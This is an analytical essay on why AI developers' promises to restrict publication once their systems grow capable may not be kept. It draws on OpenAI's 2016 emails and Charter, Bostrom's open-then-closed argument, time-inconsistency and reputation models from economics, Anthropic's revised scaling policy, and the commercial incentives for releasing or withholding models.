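# Time inconsistency in AI developers' promises to restrict publication once capabilities grow

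## The promise to publish now and close later

AI developers publish a good deal of their research, including papers, code, and sometimes the weights of a trained model, which are the numerical parameters that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Some developers have also said, while publishing, that they will publish less once their systems become capable enough to be dangerous. People who rely on this promise to close later tolerate openness today because they expect restraint in future. But when the developer has to decide whether to publish less, its circumstances will be quite unlike those in which it made the promise.

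OpenAI is the best-documented case. It launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. On 2 January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk, Altman and the chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term" because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprints the exchange from the file of Musk's lawsuit against the company.

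Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had set off the exchange by writing to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might well add to the danger. Hassabis included a link to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagines a Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who won't. If Dr. Good publishes, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and turns on the AI. Alexander worries most about a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI too fast for anyone to react to. His example is a machine that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

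Sutskever accepted the argument for the case of a hard takeoff and answered that developers could close gradually as AI got closer. But that requires some notice that AI is getting close, and in a hard takeoff nobody gets much. Alexander also guessed that the difficult part might be a few basic principles, after which little would be needed except scale. If so, the early publications would be the ones that mattered.

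OpenAI said none of this publicly at the time. Altman had just told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". OpenAI's launch post (2015) said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and did not mention stopping. So the earliest version of the promise was private, made to three colleagues who had their own stake in the project.

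OpenAI (2024) made the email public in March 2024, eight years after it was sent, in reply to Musk's lawsuit. It presented the email as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing the most advanced systems. The body of the post cut the quotation off just before the parenthesis about recruitment, but a footnote gave the full text, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the missing words the next day. When the case reached trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict is not evidence of what the founders promised about publication.

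The parenthesis gives hiring as a reason for openness, and that reason does not depend on the systems being weak. A laboratory that is close to building dangerous AI still has to hire people.

### What the Charter says about publishing

OpenAI published a firmer version of this promise on its mission page in about 2017. It said that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", and that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

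That sentence earned OpenAI some trust. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains a $30 million grant from a foundation that worried about AI risk. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, since it might turn out to be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. It cited the mission page as a sign that OpenAI now allowed for this, and wrote that it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". The case for the grant rested mostly on a partnership and a board seat, but the sentence helped remove an objection years before anyone could check whether OpenAI would do what it said.

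The Charter followed in 2018. In its last paragraph, OpenAI committed to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". (The Charter defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) At the time, those public goods included publishing most of the company's AI research, but OpenAI added that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

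The publication clause uses the verb "expect", but the Charter makes a firmer promise about the possibility that another careful project gets close to AGI first. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a trigger (an event that brings the promise into force), which was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The drafters clearly knew how to write a commitment with a trigger. The publication clause has no trigger, and it doesn't say who decides or whose concerns count.

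One can argue the other way, because the Charter's preamble commits OpenAI to all the principles that follow, and the publication clause falls under one of them. But that principle is to provide public goods, and the expected fall in publishing is an exception to it. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, similarly summarises the Charter as a commitment to publish that acknowledges possible safety and security constraints.

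That seems the right reading, and it makes the clause a forecast with a permission attached. Had OpenAI gone on publishing everything, the forecast would have been wrong, but nobody could have accused the company of breaking its word. Nor does the clause stop OpenAI from closing early, or for commercial reasons, because the Charter does not repeat the mission page's rule against secrecy for private benefit. (What force the Charter has in law is a separate matter from what its words say.)

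OpenAI later gave another account of its change of course. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by Altman, the company wrote that its original thinking about openness had been wrong and that it had given up the idea of releasing everything. That describes a change of mind, whereas the 2016 email describes a plan. Both may be true of different people in the company, or of different kinds of release. But the difference matters for anyone deciding how far to trust the next such promise, because a developer that closed on schedule has shown that it can follow a plan, and one that closed because it changed its mind has not.

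### What a developer can close

A laboratory that promises to publish less needs to specify what it will withhold. It could withhold its code but keep publishing papers, or withhold its methods but keep announcing what its systems can do.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) separated technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, timelines and the composition of ethics boards. Krakovna argued that papers and data matter more to the research process than code does, and that they are less dangerous because a reader cannot easily rebuild a working system from a paper. The result may depend on the computing set-up and on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers tune by trial and error. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI, however, would be extremely unsafe. Krakovna suggested that a developer could release the objective function,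 which specifies what the system optimises for, and withhold the code that does the optimising, so that the public could check the system's aim without obtaining the system itself.

Model weights are the extreme case, though they are not on Krakovna's list. Someone who downloads them has nothing left to reconstruct, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A promise to close later can still cover the next model, but not one whose weights are already public.

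A developer can report that a system has some ability without explaining how it built the system. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged openness about capabilities to have mixed effects. It gives governments and the public a chance to prepare, but in one simple model it makes the race between developers more dangerous, even if it reveals nothing that helps anyone design an AI. Openness about safety techniques seemed to Bostrom "unambiguously good", provided that it does not reveal too much about other things. This condition matters because a detailed account of how to control a system may also disclose a fair amount about the system itself.

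Between 26 October and 6 November 2026, OpenAI's research index listed a benchmark for laboratory science, another for everyday tasks, a pipeline that found and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, an account of how OpenAI detects misaligned behaviour in its models, a piece on engineering uses of its products, and mathematical results that its models had produced. Going by their summaries, none of these explains how OpenAI trains a frontier model. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and offers it as a place for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". All this fits the Charter's forecast rather well, including the part about sharing more safety research, but it would also fit a company that publishes whatever does not help its competitors.

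Outsiders have little means of telling whether something a developer withholds is dangerous or merely valuable, because they cannot inspect it. Krakovna noted that it is difficult to verify how much technical information an organisation shares, and to enforce either openness or secrecy. If a developer publishes something it had promised to withhold, however, everyone can see it.

### Bostrom's case for starting open and switching

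Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the strategy most carefully. His paper was already circulating in 2016, and in it he thanks Hassabis and DeepMind's other two founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments or discussion. He uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

Software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Releasing them spreads current techniques at low cost. Bostrom expects the near-term effect to be positive but small, because so much is already in the public domain.

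In the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI, however, openness removes the leader's option to pause. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can stop to do that work, but one with a short lead would lose the lead by stopping, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will press on without safeguards. The leader also loses the option of accepting a handicap, such as a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

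In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, slides from a January 2017 talk, Bostrom guessed that the leading developer would be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers share little, a few months ahead if they share a lot, and not ahead at all if they share everything. Six months of safety work would fit easily into the first lead but perhaps not into the second. Bostrom put question marks after the first two figures and gave no data for them, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

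The best policy may differ between the early and late stages of AI development. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now would have spread by other routes before the final stage, so publishing it does not hurt a future leader. A project could gain the benefits of openness early and avoid the harms later, provided that it can "start out open and then switch." Bostrom assumes, without argument, that a project can make this switch.

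The premise that early openness does little harm also has its critics. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 blog post, objects that OpenAI's published results make it easier to create close competitors to DeepMind, some of which may care less about safety. Bostrom's premise leaves out companies that get started because an idea came out early. An idea that would have leaked within five years anyway may be harmless by the final stage, but such a company will still be there, with its own staff and computers. The strength of the objection depends on how much any one laboratory's papers add to what is already public, which nobody in this exchange measured.

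Bostrom raises two further complications, and both concern the switch itself.

An open policy that the developer can reverse loses much of its purpose. People favoured openness largely because they hoped it would stop a single group from monopolising the benefits of AI, but a laboratory that can close whenever it judges the time right gives others no reason to expect that it will stay open. Bostrom describes how openness might become locked in, through a norm among researchers or through commitments that developers cannot easily back out of. Lock-in is attractive because rivals who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less motive to cut corners on safety. But it also makes closing harder. If a developer promises both to share AI with everyone and to stop sharing its science when the science becomes dangerous, evidence that it will keep one promise makes the other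 less credible.

In his email, Sutskever avoids the inconsistency by redefining "open" to mean that the company shares the benefits but keeps the science private. Under that definition, publishing no longer guarantees that the company will share the benefits, so the guarantee has to come from something else.

The other complication, which could undermine the whole strategy, appears in endnote 25. If it is easier to go from closed to open than from open to closed, then starting open carries an opportunity cost. A laboratory that starts closed can publish later, but one that starts open cannot take back what it has published, and may find that its staff and users have come to count on further releases. If closing is harder, the cautious course would be to start closed. Bostrom does not settle which direction is harder, but his observation that researchers prefer employers who let them publish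 is one reason to suspect that closing is.

The slides nevertheless favour "openness for now". In the meantime, they call for developers to coordinate or ideally pool research among trusted leading groups, commit credibly to sharing benefits and influence, and "create ability not to share science and algorithms" for as long as sharing them would be unsafe. The paper had simply assumed that developers would be able to close. The word "create" implies that they have to build that ability during the open years, though the slides don't say how.

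Alexander made the sceptic's point about such promises in 2023, in response to OpenAI's statement of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* asks readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want, as responsibly as possible, once climate change starts to be a real threat. Even if the company were sincere, an environmentalist would want to know who decides when the threat has become real, and how much the company will have at stake in that decision by then. The same concern applies to an AI laboratory that publishes now and says it will stop later. What would make it able and willing to stop when the time comes?

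## Why a sincere promise can stop being in its maker's interest

A developer can sincerely promise to restrict publication later and still have good reason to break that promise when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when announced but no longer best when it is time to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Kydland and Prescott worked out the idea for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The background paper to their Nobel Prize (2004) treats it as a problem for many kinds of policy, including tax and monetary policy.

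### Flood plains and patents

Suppose a government does not want anyone to build houses on a certain flood plain. If people build there anyway, it will want to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people were sure that the government would refuse, they would live somewhere else and no protection would be needed. But they can see that it will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. The government makes a reasonable decision at each step but ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

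A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem, but merely announcing a policy would not. People will ignore even "no flood relief, period", the blunt version in the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, if they expect the government to abandon it when a flood comes.

Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is closer to the situation of an AI developer. Inventors pay for research because a patent will let them charge a high price for the result. Once the invention exists, though, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that decided case by case would refuse the patent. Inventors would expect this and do less research. The government gets the research by promising patents, and it already has the research by the time it has to keep the promise.

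In the general two-period version, the government sets a policy in each period and people respond. What people do early on, x₁, depends partly on what they expect the later policy, π₂, to be. A government that plans everything from the start allows for this, so its calculation includes the term

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

where S is social welfare, x₂ is what people do in the later period, and X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people respond. ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the amount by which the expected policy changes early behaviour. The bracket is the amount by which early behaviour changes welfare, both directly and through x₂. When the later period arrives, x₁ is in the past and the government drops the whole term. Its choice will then match its original plan only if the term was zero all along, either because nobody looked ahead or because early behaviour made no difference.

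For an AI developer, x₁ is whatever funders, staff, regulators and rivals do during the open years because of what they expect the developer to do later. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is an example, since OpenAI would have the money whatever it later published.

### Lying, learning and new leadership

In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the government sincerely intends to keep its promise, so it is not lying. They also exclude most of the other usual explanations for breaking a promise. The government's goal stays fixed, so its values have not changed. It already knows the size and timing of the effects of its actions, so it has not learned anything new. It weighs the whole future each time it decides, so it is not short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott want to deny policymakers discretion (the freedom to decide when the time comes), but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

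A developer that breaks its promise may be time-inconsistent, or it may have learned something new. If it would have made the same promise knowing what it knows now, new information isn't the reason it broke it. A developer that withheld nothing because its systems turned out to be harmless would be responding to new information, and there would be little to complain about.

In practice the explanations are hard to tell apart. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to pause training or delay releasing new models if their capabilities outran its safety precautions. This promise concerned pausing rather than publication, but it had the same form. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilateral pauses.

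All the explanations then appeared at once. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the result of more than two years of learning. Sam Bowman, who works there, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like". Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the change a broken promise on which people had relied. The same piece quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

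Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, conceded that it had been easy to get that impression. But he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy had an escape clause releasing Anthropic from its promise if other developers did not hold themselves to similar commitments. In the comments on his post, he added that he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who had made plans because of it. Mowshowitz replied, in effect, that the old escape clause was narrower. It applied when another developer was already taking the risk and Anthropic would add little to it, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first.

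Bowman's account would count as learning if Anthropic had really expected more from governments than it got. But critics were already telling the company in 2023 that competition would weaken such commitments, so it could hardly have learned that in 2026. Unmet expectations of governments and foreseeable competition probably both played a part. Anthropic's own statements can't settle the question, since a company that had simply found its promise inconvenient would also prefer to say it had learned something.

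According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. That seems right, and openly withdrawing a promise also lets outsiders adjust before the next decision. But the company still keeps what it has already gained from the promise, such as the work of anyone who joined because of the old policy.

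### Gaining by giving up options

If a developer would later want to break a promise that is worth a lot to it now, it may gain by making sure that it cannot. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this works two decades before Kydland and Prescott. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more.

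The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that prevents or penalizes going back on one's word. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define the term in much the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and call a commitment credible when others believe its maker will follow through.

When one side has to act first, the other side's promise needs something to make it binding. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, if only he could trust the prisoner not to inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise, and might mean it, but once free would have no reason to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself. Companies can bind themselves more easily because others can take them to court. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued, which Schelling calls the power to make a promise, among the legal privileges of corporations.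 It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued.

A commitment device is weaker if the person who can enforce it can be persuaded not to. The seller of the house could offer the other party to the bet a modest sum to cancel it. This problem is severe for a developer that makes its promise to its own investors and employees, because they may share in the profits from breaking it and would be happy to release the company from it. The people who would be harmed usually have no say in whether the company is released.

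### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows when a promise to restrict publication later needs such a device. Let A be the value to the developer of the trust the promise earns, including grants, recruits who want to work somewhere careful, patience from regulators, and rivals who feel less need to hurry. The developer has already received all of these benefits by the time the trigger arrives.

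It must then decide whether to publish, for instance, the methods behind a dangerous system. Publishing brings it a private gain, B, but gives away part of its lead, which is worth L. Publishing also does harm. Most of the harm falls on other people, and h stands for the part that the developer counts against its own gain. If there is also a penalty P for breaking its word, the developer will publish when

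B − L − h > P

A does not appear in this calculation because the developer keeps it whether or not it honors the promise. The corresponding term drops out of Kydland and Prescott's calculation too.

Let A be 5, B be 6, L be 2 and h be 1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Publishing is then worth 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 to the developer. Without a penalty, the possible outcomes are as follows.

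| Do outsiders believe the promise? | What the developer does | Value of trust | Value of publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Publishes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Yes | Withholds | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No | Publishes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No | Withholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer would do best if outsiders trusted it and it published anyway, for a payoff of 8. But outsiders who understand its position will expect it to publish and won't trust it, which leaves it with 3. If it could bind itself not to publish, they would believe it and it would get 5. It therefore gains 2 by giving up the option to publish, and should be willing to accept a binding device that reduces its payoff by up to that much. The device must impose a penalty of at least 3 for publishing, since a trusted developer gets 8 if it publishes and 5 if it doesn't (assuming that it keeps its word when the two options are equal).

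More generally, a developer has reason to bind itself when B − L − h is between zero and A. If the value is below zero, the developer doesn't want to publish anyway. If it is above A, the developer would give up more by keeping the promise than it gained by making it, so a sensible developer wouldn't make it.

A developer has less reason to make a binding promise if outsiders, such as funders, will trust an unenforceable one. Suppose people partly believe an unenforceable promise, so it earns some fraction of the trust that a binding one would. Once that fraction exceeds two fifths, the developer gets more than 2 from trust and another 3 from publishing, which is more than the 5 it would get by binding itself.

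The flood-plain government faced a time-inconsistency problem even though it cared about everybody's welfare. A developer that counted all the harm would probably do better. If the total harm from publishing were 10 and the developer counted all of it, publishing would have a net value of −6, and the developer would withhold without having promised to. Part of the problem in this model is therefore ordinary selfishness, which a commitment device can offset but a more public-spirited developer would have less of.

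Now let L be 8, with everything else the same. Publishing is worth 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, so the developer withholds out of self-interest. Its promise to close is now credible without any penalty, although keeping it proves nothing about the developer's character. The promise to keep sharing is now the doubtful one. A developer that had won people over by promising to publish its methods would lose 3 by doing so, and would need to face a penalty of at least 3 for breaking the promise to have reason to keep it. OpenAI's early statement that it would not keep information private for private benefit was a promise of this kind.

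With B at 6 and h at 1, the switch comes when L reaches 5. Whether a real developer has reached that point depends on how much its lead earns and how much publication helps it hire, which are both empirical questions. The answer may differ between developers, because one that is far behind has little lead to give away.

For the same reason, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes a little too far when it argues that even companies that sincerely want to build AI safely "cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement mechanisms". That holds when L is 2 and no other penalty exists, but when L is 8, the developer's own interest is enough to make the promise credible. A penalty also need not come from a court or a regulator if the developer has a reputation to lose.

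### How far reputation can help

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether a government's fear of losing its reputation could take the place of a binding rule. Their government can lower unemployment, or reduce the real value of its debts, by creating more inflation than people expect. Its cost in each period is

(a/2) × (inflation)² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

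so inflation hurts, more steeply as it rises, while surprise inflation helps. A government free to choose in each period sets inflation at b/a. People expect this, nobody is surprised, and the government bears a cost of b²/2a for nothing. With a binding rule of zero inflation the cost would be zero. Best of all for the government would be to let people expect zero and then surprise them, which would yield a gain of b²/2a. The order is the same as in the table, with successful cheating at the top, a promise kept in the middle and justified distrust below it.

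Barro and Gordon call the gain from cheating the "temptation" and the later loss from distrust the "enforcement". In their main example, people who have been fooled expect high inflation for one period and then trust the government again. The loss is as large as the temptation, but it comes a period later, so the government discounts it. The discounted loss is smaller than the temptation, so nobody believes a promise of zero inflation.

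A weaker promise can still be credible. The lowest inflation rate that the government can credibly promise is (1 − d)/(1 + d) times the rate it would otherwise choose, or about 5 per cent of that rate if d is 0.9. Similarly, a developer that can't credibly promise to withhold everything dangerous may still be believed if it promises to withhold only the dangerous work that it would gain little by publishing.

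To apply this to the earlier example, suppose that publishing still brings a one-off gain of 3, but that trust now arrives in instalments worth 1 per period for as long as the developer keeps its word. If it publishes, it loses all future instalments. Their value today is

d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d)

and the promise holds if this is at least 3, which requires d to be at least 0.75. With d at 0.9 the future trust is worth 9, three times what is needed.

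This assumes that outsiders never forgive, which Barro and Gordon compare to capital punishment. If outsiders forgive after one period, as in the main example, the developer loses only 0.9, so it publishes. Outsiders would have to withhold their trust for four periods to make the loss exceed 3. That would be hard for investors or recruits who have few other companies to go to.

The calculation also assumes that the relationship will continue indefinitely. Suppose instead that each period has a probability q of being the last. The developer then values the next period at d(1 − q) instead of d. With d at 0.9, the promise holds only if 0.9(1 − q) is at least 0.75, so reputation is no longer enough to sustain it once q exceeds one sixth. At that probability, the relationship lasts six periods on average, so even a fairly patient developer may break its word if it expects a shorter one.

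Reputation cannot make the developer keep its promise if everyone knows exactly when its dealings with outsiders will end. In the last period the developer has no future trust to lose, so it publishes. Outsiders know this and will not trust it in that period, whatever it does beforehand. It therefore has no trust to protect in the period before, so it publishes then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

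### Expecting a decisive final stage

Some people in AI expect the development race to end, after which the leader will no longer depend on anyone's good opinion. Bostrom's argument for switching from open to closed is about such a stage, and Alexander's hard takeoff is an extreme version of it. A developer that shares this view has a high q that rises as its systems improve. Hammond and colleagues, writing about AI agents, likewise expect high stakes to create extreme pressure to defect, making trust harder to establish.

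There is little evidence that developers reason this way. Bowman endorsed a paragraph, quoted by Mowshowitz, according to which voluntary slowdowns had once looked like steps towards an agreement to "contain the intelligence explosion" but no longer did. His endorsement suggests that he takes the idea of such an explosion seriously, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic discounts its reputation for that reason.

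Reputation can last longer if outsiders are slightly unsure what sort of company they are dealing with. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than making room for it. If everybody knows this and how many competitors there will be, the store makes room every time, by the same backward reasoning. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys a fight, even an ordinary store will be willing to fight early on to keep them guessing, so they stay away. In one example, that chance is 10 per cent, and a competitor that enters gains as much if the store makes room as it loses if the store fights. Every competitor then stays out until only three are left, however many there were at the start.

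This is only partly reassuring for a promise to restrict publication later. Outsiders may suspect that a developer would withhold dangerous work however much it lost by doing so, and a developer that wouldn't will want to encourage that suspicion. It may well withhold things for years while the stakes are low. But Kreps and Wilson's result covers every encounter except possibly the last few, which are the ones people care about when the final stage is decisive. A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence about the final decision.

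Schelling suggested breaking a large promise into many small ones, so that neither side ever risks much and each can stop if the other cheats. For example, two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can take turns giving small amounts. Developers could similarly adopt a series of modest restrictions. This would not help much if the series ended in one very large decision, since breaking the promise at that point would be as tempting as before.

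In a final stage, reputation may no longer hold developers to their promises, but the leader does not need it to keep its methods secret. A lead is worth more than ever at that point, so L is probably large and the leader will withhold anyway. The promises at risk are those that then go against the leader's interest, such as sharing the benefits or, as OpenAI's Charter provides, stopping work to help a competitor. For a developer that is behind, L is small, and it might publish to deny the leader its advantage, since neither self-interest nor reputation would make it keep a promise to restrict publication.

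### What the result depends on

The argument depends most on the developer receiving the benefits of trust before it decides whether to publish. If funders and staff could hold back 3 of the 5 units until they saw what the developer did, it would gain nothing on balance by publishing, and the promise would hold. Some trust does work this way, since employees can resign and customers can leave, but a foundation cannot ask for a spent grant back. A developer that wanted to be believed could arrange to receive more of the benefit later, but few are likely to do this when they need money now.

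Outsiders must also have some ability to predict what the developer will do. Kydland and Prescott note that partial predictability is enough for their argument. With no foresight, outsiders would fully trust the promise even if the developer was going to break it, and breaking it would hurt only the people who had relied on it.

Finally, a penalty works only if somebody can tell that the developer has broken its promise. Outsiders can see what a developer publishes, but not whether its systems have reached the level at which it promised to restrict publication. If only the developer can judge how dangerous its system is, it can publish, say that the system has not reached that level, and avoid the penalty. Schelling noted that when people cannot observe what they care about, they have to bargain over something they can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman by the sale rather than by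 effort. The publication clause in OpenAI's Charter mentions "safety and security concerns", which nobody outside the company can observe.

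## Commercial incentives to publish or withhold

How much a developer loses by publishing depends largely on what it sells. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models. If either company published its training methods, rivals could build a similar product sooner, and if it published the weights, customers could run the model without paying. L, the value of the lead that such a company would give away by publishing, is therefore large, so the company would want to keep its methods secret even if they were harmless.

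A company may still have reasons to give ideas away, and Bostrom lists several. Copying takes time and effort, so an inventor keeps a head start even if it hides nothing. Doing original research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to use other people's research. A company can also profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that works out how to extract ore it previously could not. Other mines can copy the technique, but the company still benefits from being able to extract its own ore.

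In August 2026, Nvidia was paying $6 billion to license the model-building technology of a start-up called Poolside, and hiring more than 100 of its engineers, to build an open-weight model. Tao (2026), in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, quotes the Chinese analyst Chen Jing, who explains that a chipmaker would do this because the more widely models spread, the more chips people need to train and run them. A company that rents out computers could publish models for the same reason.

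Start-ups also publish to get noticed. Chinese start-up Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 reached the top of the Arena leaderboard within 24 hours of its release in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国AI开放权重呼声升高，中国模型竞争力促成双轨战略* (2026). An unknown company with few customers gives up little by publishing, but this motive weakens as the company succeeds and has sales to protect. A start-up's promise to restrict publication later may therefore be quite believable, but it is likely to do so once it has a product to sell, possibly well before its models become dangerous.

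Companies' public positions on openness follow their business models fairly closely. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were stressing the safety and intellectual-property risks of highly capable models and lobbying regulators for closer scrutiny, according to Huxiu's account of a New York Times report.

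Google fits this pattern less neatly because its interests conflict. It should gain from free models because it sells advertising and cloud computing, but it also sells access to its own model, Gemini. Its absence from the letter suggests that selling access may have mattered more, though it may have had other reasons not to sign.

Meta makes most of its money from advertising and was for years the main American advocate of open models near the frontier. By August 2025 it had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls, citing "novel safety concerns", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). It still signed the 2026 letter, which asked governments not to restrict open weights but did not require Meta to release any.

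### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a paid service. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives exam results, benchmark scores and a long account of the model's risks, but only a few general facts about how OpenAI built it. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it using human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, how it built the dataset and the training method.

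One graph shows how carefully OpenAI chose what to publish and what to withhold. To show that it could predict a large model's performance from much smaller training runs, the company plotted the runs against the computing power each had used, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the prediction worked without learning how much computing power GPT-4 took.

OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the rest. It did not rank them, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, did in an interview with Kahn (2023). He said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that limiting information for safety would become important in future, when models could easily do serious harm. Fortune (2023) also quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a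 reason as the competitive side".

Seven years after Sutskever's 2016 email, OpenAI had become less open, but by his own account the danger meant to justify this had mostly not materialized. The Charter allowed OpenAI to become less open, but on its earlier mission page the company had ruled out secrecy for private benefit, and Sutskever was now describing almost exactly that.

Safety concerns could justify withholding research early. Anything rivals learned from GPT-4 would have helped them build its successors, and a company with no practice at keeping secrets may do it badly when it matters. Bostrom's slides had called for developers to build the ability to withhold research before they needed it. But Sutskever put competition ahead of safety when he explained OpenAI's secrecy, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's commercial motives.

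OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. These advisers might have been able to distinguish details that were dangerous to publish from those that were only commercially valuable. In the report, OpenAI did not name the advisers, set a date, or promise to publish their advice.

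### DeepMind before and after Gemini

DeepMind's commercial position changed while Demis Hassabis remained in charge, so the same laboratory can be compared under different incentives. For years it worked without pressure to add to Google's profits. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with freeing DeepMind's scientists to do research without worrying much about revenue. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined organisation became responsible for Gemini.

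In 2025, current and former DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that publishing had become much harder. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarises their account. Papers that might interest competitors went through a stricter review, and management delayed some for up to six months and blocked others. The blocked work included sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer". DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed because of the merger.

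Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current Google researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the Transformer paper" now. That paper described the design that OpenAI later used for GPT-4, and Google then had to catch up with OpenAI, which had built a product on it. Google's managers very likely drew a lesson about publishing from this.

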